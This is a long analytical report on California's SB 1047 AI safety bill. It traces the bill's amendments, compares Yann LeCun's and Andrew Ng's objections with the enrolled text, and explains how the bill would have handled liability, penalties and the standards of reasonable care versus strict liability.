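# Yann LeCun's claims about liability under California's SB 1047, tested against the bill's text

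## What was SB 1047, and how did it move through the legislature?

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models and let the state sue companies that violated them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting among other things that it sorted models by size rather than by use.

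Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was one of the bill's best-known critics. He said that it would kill open-source AI, start-ups and academic research on large models. His complaint was largely about who would be liable when somebody used a model to do harm. Wiener and the committees amended the bill ten times in under seven months, so a claim about it that was fair in May could be wrong by September.

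The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), opens with the legislature's reasons. AI could bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, but without proper human control it might also help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or weapons for cyberattack. The duties that follow all concern "critical harms", which the bill defined narrowly:

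- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Deepfakes, biased hiring software and everyday fraud were outside its scope.

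### Which models the bill covered

To train a model, a developer runs a very large amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, not a rate, although some summaries of the bill wrote "FLOPS", which usually means operations per second. Training occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months, so the number of operations can also be converted into a dollar cost.

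The enrolled version of SB 1047, which went to the governor, defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost above $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The compute threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25 and estimated that the most advanced models of the day used roughly a tenth of the compute in the bill's threshold. By that estimate, the bill would have covered no model that existed at the time of the hearing.

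The bill covered a model only if it passed both the computing test and the cost test. The two thresholds coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If the price of computing then halves, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and falls outside the bill; a developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million threshold. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operations threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech described the cost test as a way to exclude models from small companies. For a start-up or a university laboratory, it was the more durable of the two protections because no regulator could lower the threshold.

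The bill needed a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, usually to adapt it to some task. Fine-tuning can take far less data than the original training. According to leaked and perhaps unreliable specifications cited in the Assembly committee's analysis, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less data.

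Under the enrolled bill, a fine-tuned model became a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill's sponsors stressed in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less had no duties as a developer. Below those limits, a modified copy generally remained a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had to take its risks into account. In June, the committee's staff had already noted that the original developer would have to vouch for the model across fine-tuning of up to nearly a third of its original compute, and conceded that this might not be possible.

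In the final wording, the definition of a derivative repeats the phrase about a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, this meant that a copy that had only been fine-tuned, at a cost of $1 million, was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, because unmodified copies and copies altered in other ways did count as derivatives. But the phrase remained in the enrolled text, so a court would have had to interpret it.

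An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. LeCun and most others in the debate called such models "open source". The bill applied the same thresholds to open and closed models, but a company that has published its weights cannot recall them or supervise what people do with them.

### What developers had to do

Most of the duties applied at particular stages of a model's development. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modification by others, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer then had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give the state's Attorney General the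 full version on request. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

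The bill also required an outside auditor to check the developer's compliance annually beginning in 2026, and a senior officer to sign a yearly statement to the Attorney General. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of learning of them. The bill barred retaliation against employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would approve the regulations.

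Senator Scott Wiener called all this a "light touch" measure that codified what the largest companies had already promised to do. That description leaves out that companies would no longer have been free to drop those promises. His office also said, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, that the bill would "establish" CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The enrolled text only set up a consortium to write a framework for CalCompute by January 2026, and even that depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget. The bill itself therefore did not provide the cluster that someone might count as compensation for academic researchers.

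The enrolled bill created civil liability, under which a court can order a defendant to pay money or stop doing something. The Attorney General would bring the suits over breaches of the safety duties. The bill had no criminal penalties, though drafts before August had one criminal element, a requirement that company officers certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

### From introduction to veto

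The $100 million cost floor first appears in the California Legislature's print of 5 June. The spring text, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models of similar performance, regardless of cost. The June print also reproduces the wording it replaced, which covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

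Training methods improve, so a fixed level of performance takes less computing power, and less money, every year. Under the old test, a start-up that cheaply reached the 2024 frontier some years later could have had a covered model. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a policy tracker's account of the change, confirms that Wiener's amendment both added the cost test and removed the "similar or greater performance" models. It adds that some supporters of regulation thought this weakened the bill.

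The Senate passed the bill on 21 May with no minimum dollar threshold, and the printed text had none until 5 June. That date matters because LeCun first commented on the bill at about this time.

The dates and committee stages below come from the official action history, as copied by the bill tracker FastDemocracy in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The "limited duty exemption" in the table let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining for itself that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The exemption got that name in the 16 April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

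| Date (2024) | Version | What mattered in it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | Wiener's original text, in the Senate |
| 20 March | Amended in Senate | Wiener's own changes, ahead of the Judiciary Committee hearing |
| 8 April | Amended in Senate | Changes from the Judiciary Committee, which approved the bill 9–0 |
| 16 April | Amended in Senate | "Limited duty exemption" replaces "positive safety determination" |
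| 30 April | Amended in Senate | Wiener's own changes, ahead of the Appropriations Committee hearing |
| 16 May | Amended in Senate | The text that the Senate passed on 21 May, with no cost floor |
| 5 June | Amended in Assembly | $100 million floor added; "similar performance" test removed |
| 20 June | Amended in Assembly | Limited duty exemption removed; fine-tuning threshold fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations |
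| 3 July | Amended in Assembly | Changes from the Assembly Judiciary Committee; 10^26 operations and $100 million kept |
| 19 August | Amended in Assembly | $10 million floor for fine-tuning; "reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" |
| 22 August | Amended in Assembly | Last changes before the Assembly vote |
| 3 September | Enrolled | Final text, presented to the governor on 9 September |
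| 29 September | Vetoed | No further version |

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records 48 votes for the bill and 16 against on 28 August, and the next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9. Wiener's office reported different counts, giving the Assembly vote as 49–15 and, in a second release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the last Senate vote as 29–9. This report uses the official counts, but the bill passed under either set.

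Opposition grew as the bill advanced, even while amendments were narrowing it. No one voted against it in the three Senate committees in the spring. In the Assembly, the committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 9–1 in early July and 11–3 in mid-August. The number of senators voting no rose from one in May to nine by the end. The bill passed comfortably, but its 48 Assembly votes were too few to override a veto, which in California requires two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The legislature did not override the veto.

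### Who was for it and who was against

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its most prominent scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Its opponents included trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress; the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li; several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi; and the companies OpenAI and Meta. Meta had a particular stake because it spent heavily on training its Llama models and then released their weights for anyone to download. LeCun was both a leading AI researcher and a senior employee of Meta, whose future models the bill might well have covered.

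## What did LeCun say about the bill, and who answered him?

LeCun argued against SB 1047 mostly in short posts on X between June and September 2024. He had stated the principle behind them in 2021, before the bill existed, when he told the news agency AFP, "I am generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology" (*Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*, The Star, 2021). He was discussing the European Union's proposed AI rules. He was sceptical of them, though milder than Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who called them a disaster. LeCun already worked for Facebook, now Meta, so the interview cannot show that his view was independent of his employer's interests.

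### LeCun's statements in date order

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, quoted several of LeCun's first posts on the bill in *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* (2024), which had appeared by 18 June. In one, LeCun wrote, "Regulating basic technology will put an end to innovation." In another, he asked whether the bill, then awaiting a vote in the Assembly, would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He also shared other people's posts, including a prediction that the bill would probably destroy California's "fantastic history of technological innovation". Piper wrote that one of LeCun's major objections was that the bill addressed science-fiction risks.

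Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, dates the question about California's technology industry to June but gives no day. The day matters a little because the bill's printed text did not include the $100 million floor until 5 June. Some supporters of regulation thought the June amendments had weakened the bill. One of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), blamed this in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* on industry lobbying and "hyperbolic false claims".

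LeCun then warned that AI start-ups depend on open-source AI for their existence, and that academics could not do research on large models if it disappeared. He added, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." Lovely quoted this in August without dating it, but the website Creati.ai published a close paraphrase on 1 July, in *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024), so LeCun had probably written it by then. The paraphrase adds that Meta would be fine because it could stop releasing open models.

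On 1 July LeCun also called the bill's author an "apocalyptic cult guru" posing as the director of an academic think tank, according to Benzinga's *Meta, Google Slam California's AI Safety Bill*. He attached a clip of the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety. That organisation's Action Fund was one of the bill's sponsors, but the bill's author was Wiener. Both reports of the post may be unreliable, because Benzinga used software to generate its story, and Creati.ai gave the insult as "doomsday cult master" and wrongly named Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology writer, as the bill's author.

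At the end of the passage that Lovely quoted, LeCun wrote of dying start-ups, "Seems pretty apocalyptic to me." Some summaries of the debate say he predicted "apocalyptic consequences" and cite VentureBeat, but that phrase does not appear in VentureBeat's article on his dispute with the bill's supporters. The passage Lovely quoted has the closest wording with a good source.

On 12 July LeCun praised an "excellent argument" against the bill by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, and wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI and significantly slow down or stop AI innovation". *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces the post in full. By mid-July Fortune (2024) was listing LeCun, Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li as prominent scientific opponents of the bill.

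In August LeCun backed Li, who had written in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Lovely pointed out that Wiener had by then amended the shutdown requirement so that it did not apply to open models outside the developer's control.

On 9 September, after the legislature had passed the bill, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies sent Newsom a letter urging him to sign it. They cited severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter the next day. On 11 September, VentureBeat reported, LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He attributed this to inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates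 of their employer's lead". That explanation might fit some of the employees who signed, but it fits Hinton badly because he had left Google the year before.

After the veto, Ng thanked LeCun in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* as one of the people instrumental in defeating the bill. Ng also named the investors Martin Casado and Marc Andreessen and the head of Y Combinator, Garry Tan.

### Ng's letters

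LeCun's posts were too short to explain how the bill would cause the damage he predicted. Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a longer case against the bill in the letters that open its newsletter. LeCun endorsed that case in July, but the arguments below are Ng's, and LeCun may not have accepted every step.

The case starts from the distinction LeCun had drawn in 2021 between technologies and applications. Ng attributed it to both LeCun and himself in *Keep Open Source Free*, which he wrote while France and Germany were objecting to parts of the EU's AI Act. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build, is a technology. A website that uses the model to offer a chat service is an application, as is a medical device that uses it to talk to patients. Ng accepted that some applications are risky and that governments should regulate them, but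 he objected to regulating the underlying model.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng applied this to liability under SB 1047. He focused on the term "hazardous capability", under which, in his reading, a company that built a large model might be liable if someone else used it to cause, say, $500 million of damage. He argued that no builder could practically ensure this would never happen, so the bill would stifle model builders, especially open-source developers. The argument depends on the word "ensure". Ng was right that nobody could give a guarantee, but the drafts of the time required reasonable assurance, which they said did not mean full or practical certainty.

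The bill also changed after that letter. On 20 June it lost the limited duty exemption, which depended on the same term. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, complained in *AI #69* that almost everyone had misread the exemption as a requirement when it was an opportunity, and that the Chamber of Commerce had fought hard to remove it. *Blenders Versus Bombs* therefore criticizes an earlier version of the bill, not the final one.

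The argument LeCun praised on 12 July was most likely Ng's letter in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*. Ng wrote that he was still alarmed by the bill's progress and called the bill an attack on open source. He repeated that it made the mistake of regulating technology, and added that it would therefore not make AI meaningfully safer. He considered the bill's specific mechanisms especially "pernicious" for open source.

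Large AI companies made much the same complaint. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta, OpenAI and their trade associations predicted that innovation would suffer if the state regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms people cause with them.

The distinction between technology and application works well for a medical device or a hiring tool, where a business sells a product and a regulator can inspect it, but less well for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who downloads a model to help make a weapon is not offering an application, and no agency will review the use beforehand. Criminal law still applies to that person, but prosecution would usually come too late to prevent mass casualties. Ng and LeCun could reply that models give such people little help, but that is a claim about how dangerous AI is, which the distinction does not establish.

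### Readings of the law, predictions and judgements of opponents

The table gives the bill's text as it stood at the time of each statement and groups the statements by what would be needed to check them.

| Date (2024) | LeCun's statement | Text in print | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Regulating basic technology will end innovation | 5 June text, or the 16 May text if he posted in the first days of June | A reading of the law and a prediction |
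| June | Does the bill spell the end of California's technology industry? | As above | A prediction, put as a question |
| June | The bill addresses science-fiction risks | As above | A judgement about AI risk |
| By 1 July | No open-source AI means no start-ups and no academic research on large models | Probably the 20 June text | A prediction |
| 1 July | The bill's author is a "cult guru" | 20 June text | A judgement of opponents |
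| 12 July | The bill would "essentially kill open source AI" | 3 July text | A prediction |
| August | Support for Li's article | Probably the 3 July text | Mostly a prediction, and Li's |
| 11 September | Supporters have a "distorted view" of near-term AI | Enrolled bill | A judgement of opponents, resting on a forecast |

These posts contain very little legal argument, and none cites a provision of the bill. Their clearest reading of the bill is that SB 1047 regulated "basic technology". That description was broadly fair, because the main duties applied to training and releasing a model, regardless of how it was later used.

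The warning about start-ups does contain a legal step, but LeCun left it unstated. Spelled out, the argument seems to go like this:

1. The bill makes a developer answerable for what other people do with its model.
2. A company cannot control a model once it has published the weights, so it stops publishing them.
3. Start-ups and universities cannot afford to train such models themselves, so they lose what they build on and study.

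Only the first step can be checked against the bill's text. The second is a guess about how cautious companies would be, and the third depends on what other open models would remain available, including older and foreign ones. The argument doesn't require a start-up or a laboratory to train a covered model. The bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million, but pointing this out doesn't answer the argument, because the harm LeCun described would reach small users through the decisions of large companies.

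Meta's official position was similar. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by Benzinga that the bill would jeopardise the open-source models that start-ups and small businesses depend on. He also objected that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist", a legal complaint that LeCun's posts do not make.

Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can compare either side's predictions with what happened. Piper wrote that claims about the end of California's technology industry were "guaranteed to age poorly". Lovely quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill, predicting that it would not stifle AI progress. The remaining question is what the bill's text would have given a company reason to do.

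### Who replied

Two journalists, Piper and Lovely, answered LeCun by name. Wiener and Bengio addressed their best-known replies to other people.

Wiener wrote three letters defending the bill. He sent the first on 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, so he could not have been answering LeCun's posts from June and later. The second, on 1 July, went to the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Wiener accused them of making inaccurate statements about the bill, including that it would send developers to prison for failing to anticipate harms and would effectively ban open-source releases. The claim about open source is close to LeCun's, though in the posts above he predicted that open source would die and did not say that the bill banned it. The third letter, on 11 August, went to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee,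 who had argued that the bill was premature because the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy".

Wiener also answered critics in the press. In a July interview, Piper (2024) raised several objections with him, including who decides what counts as an unreasonable risk. The day after LeCun's "cult guru" post, the Associated Press quoted Wiener as saying, "This is not about smaller AI models." He was right, but the remark does not address LeCun's indirect argument about start-ups.

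Bengio replied to Li in Fortune on 15 August with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He agreed with her call for a "moonshot mentality" but thought such a project needed rigorous safety protocols, which companies under pressure to make profits would not reliably adopt on their own. Like Li, he preferred federal rules, but he supported a state law because Congress was gridlocked. LeCun had sided with Li, so this indirect reply is the closest the two Turing laureates came to an exchange over the bill.

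Piper replied in part that if LeCun was right that catastrophic risks from AI were science fiction, the mass-casualty events would never happen, and the bill would look embarrassing in ten years without having killed innovation. This is a good answer to the fear of being sued after a disaster. It is a weaker answer to objections about the bill's other requirements, because a developer would have had to write protocols and pay for tests even if its models were harmless. Piper acknowledged part of this problem when she called the worry about open source reasonable and accepted that companies might hold back safe models out of "excess legalistic caution".

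Lovely opened with LeCun's June question and treated the warning about start-ups as hyperbole. Lovely also relied on the $100 million threshold to answer that warning. Most of the detailed rebuttal answered a16z and Li. The article, published on 15 August, defended the "reasonable assurance" standard, which Wiener's amendments replaced with reasonable care the same day. Both the article and Ng's earlier letter therefore give a different standard from the one in the enrolled bill.

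Among independent analysts, the Carnegie Endowment published a general assessment of the bill on 11 September, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, also examined the critics' claims. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, bears most directly on LeCun's warning. Lee thought the rules on fine-tuned copies could seriously worry Meta's lawyers, since Meta probably could not stop someone from downloading a Llama model and training away its refusals to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making. If he was right, "Meta will be fine" was true only if Meta stopped releasing its largest models.

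## When would a developer have been liable for someone else's misuse?

How much Meta's lawyers had to fear depends on what the enrolled bill required before a court could make a developer pay for someone else's attack. LeCun's posts do not address this. The most explicit legal claim he endorsed was in Fei-Fei Li's Fortune article, which he backed in August. *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputing her article, quotes Li as writing that when someone misuses a model, the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer of that model".

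Neither part of that claim matches the bill's final text. SB 1047's rules would have applied to developers, their contractors and auditors, and the operators of large computing clusters, but not to people who misused models. Any liability for an attacker would have come from other laws. The original developer could have been liable, but only if it had broken one of the bill's rules itself.

### From an attack to a penalty

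In the California Legislature's enrolled text, the route from an attack to a penalty runs through sections 22602, 22603 and 22606:

1. The defendant was the "developer" of a covered model. A business that merely hosted another company's model was not one.
2. The developer broke a duty in section 22603. Most of these duties concerned the risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
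3. The breach caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or it constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety.
4. The Attorney General decided to sue. The bill itself gave victims no right to sue over a breach of section 22603, though it left their existing rights alone.

This list does not separately require a critical harm for a penalty, only harm to a person or to property. Section 22603 uses the term "critical harm" to define what a developer had to test for and guard against. Suppose a company skipped its tests and an attacker then used the model to do $60 million of damage to a water system, far below the $500 million in the definition of a critical harm. Under the wording of section 22606, the Attorney General could still have asked for a penalty if the missing tests had led to the damage.

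Supporters often described the bill more narrowly. In the short summary of his *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a developer could be fined only for a violation that caused or materially enabled a critical harm. A developer's lawyers would surely have argued the same, on the ground that a law about catastrophes should not punish smaller accidents. A court might have agreed, but the enrolled text does not contain that limit.

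The requirement that the breach cause the harm would have protected developers in some cases. If a company had filed a compliance statement late and an attacker had later misused its model, the company would have broken the law, but the late filing would not have caused the harm. The penalty clause also uses only the word "causes", while the definition of critical harm includes "materially enabled". A developer could therefore have argued that the attacker caused the damage, not its own failure to test. That argument would have made the penalty nearly useless in cases of misuse, so a court would probably have rejected it where the tests were meant to guard against that misuse.

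Some duties required only reasonable care. A developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards", so the failure of a sensible safeguard would not have been a breach. But a developer also had to assess the model before release, retain an auditor and follow its own written protocol, and being careful in general would not have excused skipping any of these.

The duty to follow the protocol could have given developers some reason to write modest protocols. A company that promised more testing than the law required would have been in breach if it did slightly less than it had promised, while a company that promised only the minimum and kept to it would not. However, a protocol too weak to amount to reasonable care would itself have been a violation.

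Section 22603(c) would have barred a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. That wording includes nothing about what the developer knew or how carefully it had looked for the risk. The Attorney General could therefore have argued that a company broke the rule by releasing a model that was in fact too dangerous, even if competent tests had missed the danger.

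A court would probably have judged the risk by what a reasonable person could have known at the time. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which came from the bill's supporters, similarly defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. Still, this provision is the closest the enrolled text came to liability without fault.

### When a model "materially enabled" a harm

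The bill did not define "materially enable", which thezvi read as making a significant contribution that was "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". The supporters' summary predicts that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning the harm would not have happened without it.

*My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to a terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon. Its author supported the bill and had checked the basic legal concepts with a law professor, whom one of the bill's sponsors had recommended. The post distinguishes these cases:

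- If the model gives the same advice as Google, its help does not count.
- If it halves the cost of the weapon, its help probably doesn't count, because a determined terrorist would pay double.
- If it cuts the cost a hundredfold, its help probably counts.
- If it gives advice that every human expert would refuse to give, its help probably counts too.

In the second case, much would have depended on the attacker's budget. Halving the cost makes little difference to a well-funded group, but it could be decisive for someone with very little money, and a but-for test would then count the model as a cause. Even according to the post, material contribution is a less established concept than reasonable care. All these readings come from supporters of the bill, and none would have bound a judge.

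The definition of critical harm was narrower for cyberattacks. The model had to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it, so general lessons in network security would not have been enough. The target also had to be critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition's appeal to vote against the bill, objected that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. Such a campaign could have qualified under the clause on models that act with little human oversight, but only if it did harm on a catastrophic scale, which rules out nearly all phishing.

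Section 22602(g)(2) excluded some harms from the definition. The most important exclusion for misuse covered harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained that the words "ordinary person" were meant to prevent a developer from relying on material that only a specialist could find and use. If a model combined obscure virology papers into a plan for a biological weapon, the resulting harm would still count.

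Commenters on *My takes on SB 1047* disagreed about how far this exclusion reached. One argued that a developer could be liable for passing on public information that an ordinary person would not know, and that the "ordinary person" of tort law knows very little. Another replied, in a reading closer to the bill's text, that the test was what such a person could access, not what the person already knew.

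The second commenter also pointed out that AI models too small for the bill to cover counted as public sources. The exclusion would therefore have grown as small models improved. But a competitor's covered model did not count, so two large developers could not have escaped liability by each arguing that the other's model provided the same information.

The exclusion applied only to information. It did not cover a case where the model itself broke into a control system, even if an ordinary person could have looked up how to do so.

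The bill also excluded from its definition of critical harm any damage involving a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do that damage. For example, if an attacker wrote a hacking tool and used a covered model only to translate its menus, the damage done by the tool would not have been a critical harm.

The last exclusion covered harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin's example was a malicious user who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. thezvi went further and read the amendment as counting only harms that resulted from the developer's failure to take care, but the exclusion does not mention care. Every harm that a model enables can be traced to the model's creation,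 so this provision probably added little to the but-for test.

### What the Attorney General could ask for

If the Attorney General proved a violation by a developer, section 22606(a) made these remedies available:

| Remedy | Limit on the amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute; 30% for any subsequent violation | The violation harmed people or property, or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety, on or after 1 January 2026 |
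| Injunction or declaration | Not applicable | None in the bill beyond a violation |
| Monetary damages | None | None in the bill beyond a violation, but there must be a loss to compensate |
| Punitive damages | None in the bill | Those in section 3294(a) of California's Civil Code: clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud |
| Legal fees, costs and other relief | None | None in the bill beyond a violation; the court decides what other relief is appropriate |

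The penalty depended on what the developer had spent on computing power, not on how much damage the attack did. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum for a first violation was about $10 million. The law professor Gabriel Weil criticised this method in his review of the spring draft, *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). He wrote that training costs are easy to calculate but may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. The enrolled bill kept the same percentages.

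Damages had no cap, and after a catastrophe they would have been far larger than the penalty. Penalties would have gone to a state fund for law enforcement, but the bill did not specify who would have received damages. The supporters' summary says only that courts could order damages to redress the harm that violations caused.

### Did a lawsuit have to wait for harm?

Wiener's August amendments restricted fines, and some accounts reported that they also restricted when the state could sue. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but that the Attorney General could still ask a company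 to stop an operation the office considered dangerous.

The enrolled text does not support the Brookings version. Section 22606(a) allows a civil action "for a violation of this chapter" and then lists what the state can recover. The condition about harm or imminent risk applies to only one item on that list, the penalty for developers, and not to injunctions.

A computing cluster operator that failed to check its customers also faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Attorney General could not usually have collected that penalty if every suit had required actual or imminent harm. Brookings was wrong about the kind of harm too, because the penalty for developers did not require a critical harm.

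*California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, more accurately describes the amendment as a limit on civil penalties. Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, also attaches the condition to penalties and lists damages and injunctions separately.

Calvin wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". This limit comes from general law, not the bill, and it concerns injury that a court can still prevent. A company preparing to release a very capable model without any tests would have been a plausible target, but not one whose published protocol lacked a paragraph.

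The August amendments also removed explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model as remedies. But the court could still order any other relief it considered appropriate, which may have included shutting down or deleting a model.

The bill therefore still allowed legal action against a developer before anyone had been hurt, but in a weaker form, since the developer normally risked a court order and not a fine. For a company with a new model ready to sell, an order to stop and test it might have cost more than a fine.

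### Reasonable care and strict liability

Under the enrolled bill, a developer had to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. *My takes on SB 1047* describes this as a cost-benefit test and compares it with driving. Cars would kill far fewer people at 2 miles an hour, but driving at normal speeds isn't considered negligent, because the benefits far outweigh the harm from accidents. By the same reasoning, a developer could release a model that carried some risk.

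The business coalition asked in its alert whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility that someone would use it for a critical harm. Release could be reasonable under a negligence standard, because the bill prohibited it only when the risk was unreasonable.

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

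- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could lose with an excellent protocol or win with a mediocre one. The bill therefore offered no safe harbour, meaning no set of steps would guarantee protection from liability.

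The comparison with other developers came closest to a usable benchmark, since companies would have had to publish redacted protocols and could have pointed to one another's in court. The comparison could have helped safety, because one unusually careful company would have made its competitors look worse, but if the whole industry tested badly, every company could have called its own protocol comparable.

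Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, crop dusting and the disposal of hazardous waste. Under the usual legal test, as Weil gave it, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. He thought that training the largest AI models met both conditions and that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models caused.

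Weil objected that SB 1047 did not impose strict liability. The spring draft made developers liable only when they failed to take the precautions it set out. Weil argued that because nobody knew how to make these models safe, the Attorney General would find it extremely hard to prove that a safety plan had fallen short when no one had yet thought of a better one. In his view, strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better methods themselves.

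Weil also answered the concern that strict liability would hold back innovation. If a model does more good than harm, he wrote, building it should still be profitable after the developer has paid for the harm. This argument works best for a company that charges for its model. A company that gives its model away collects little of the value others get from it, but would still have to pay for the damage.

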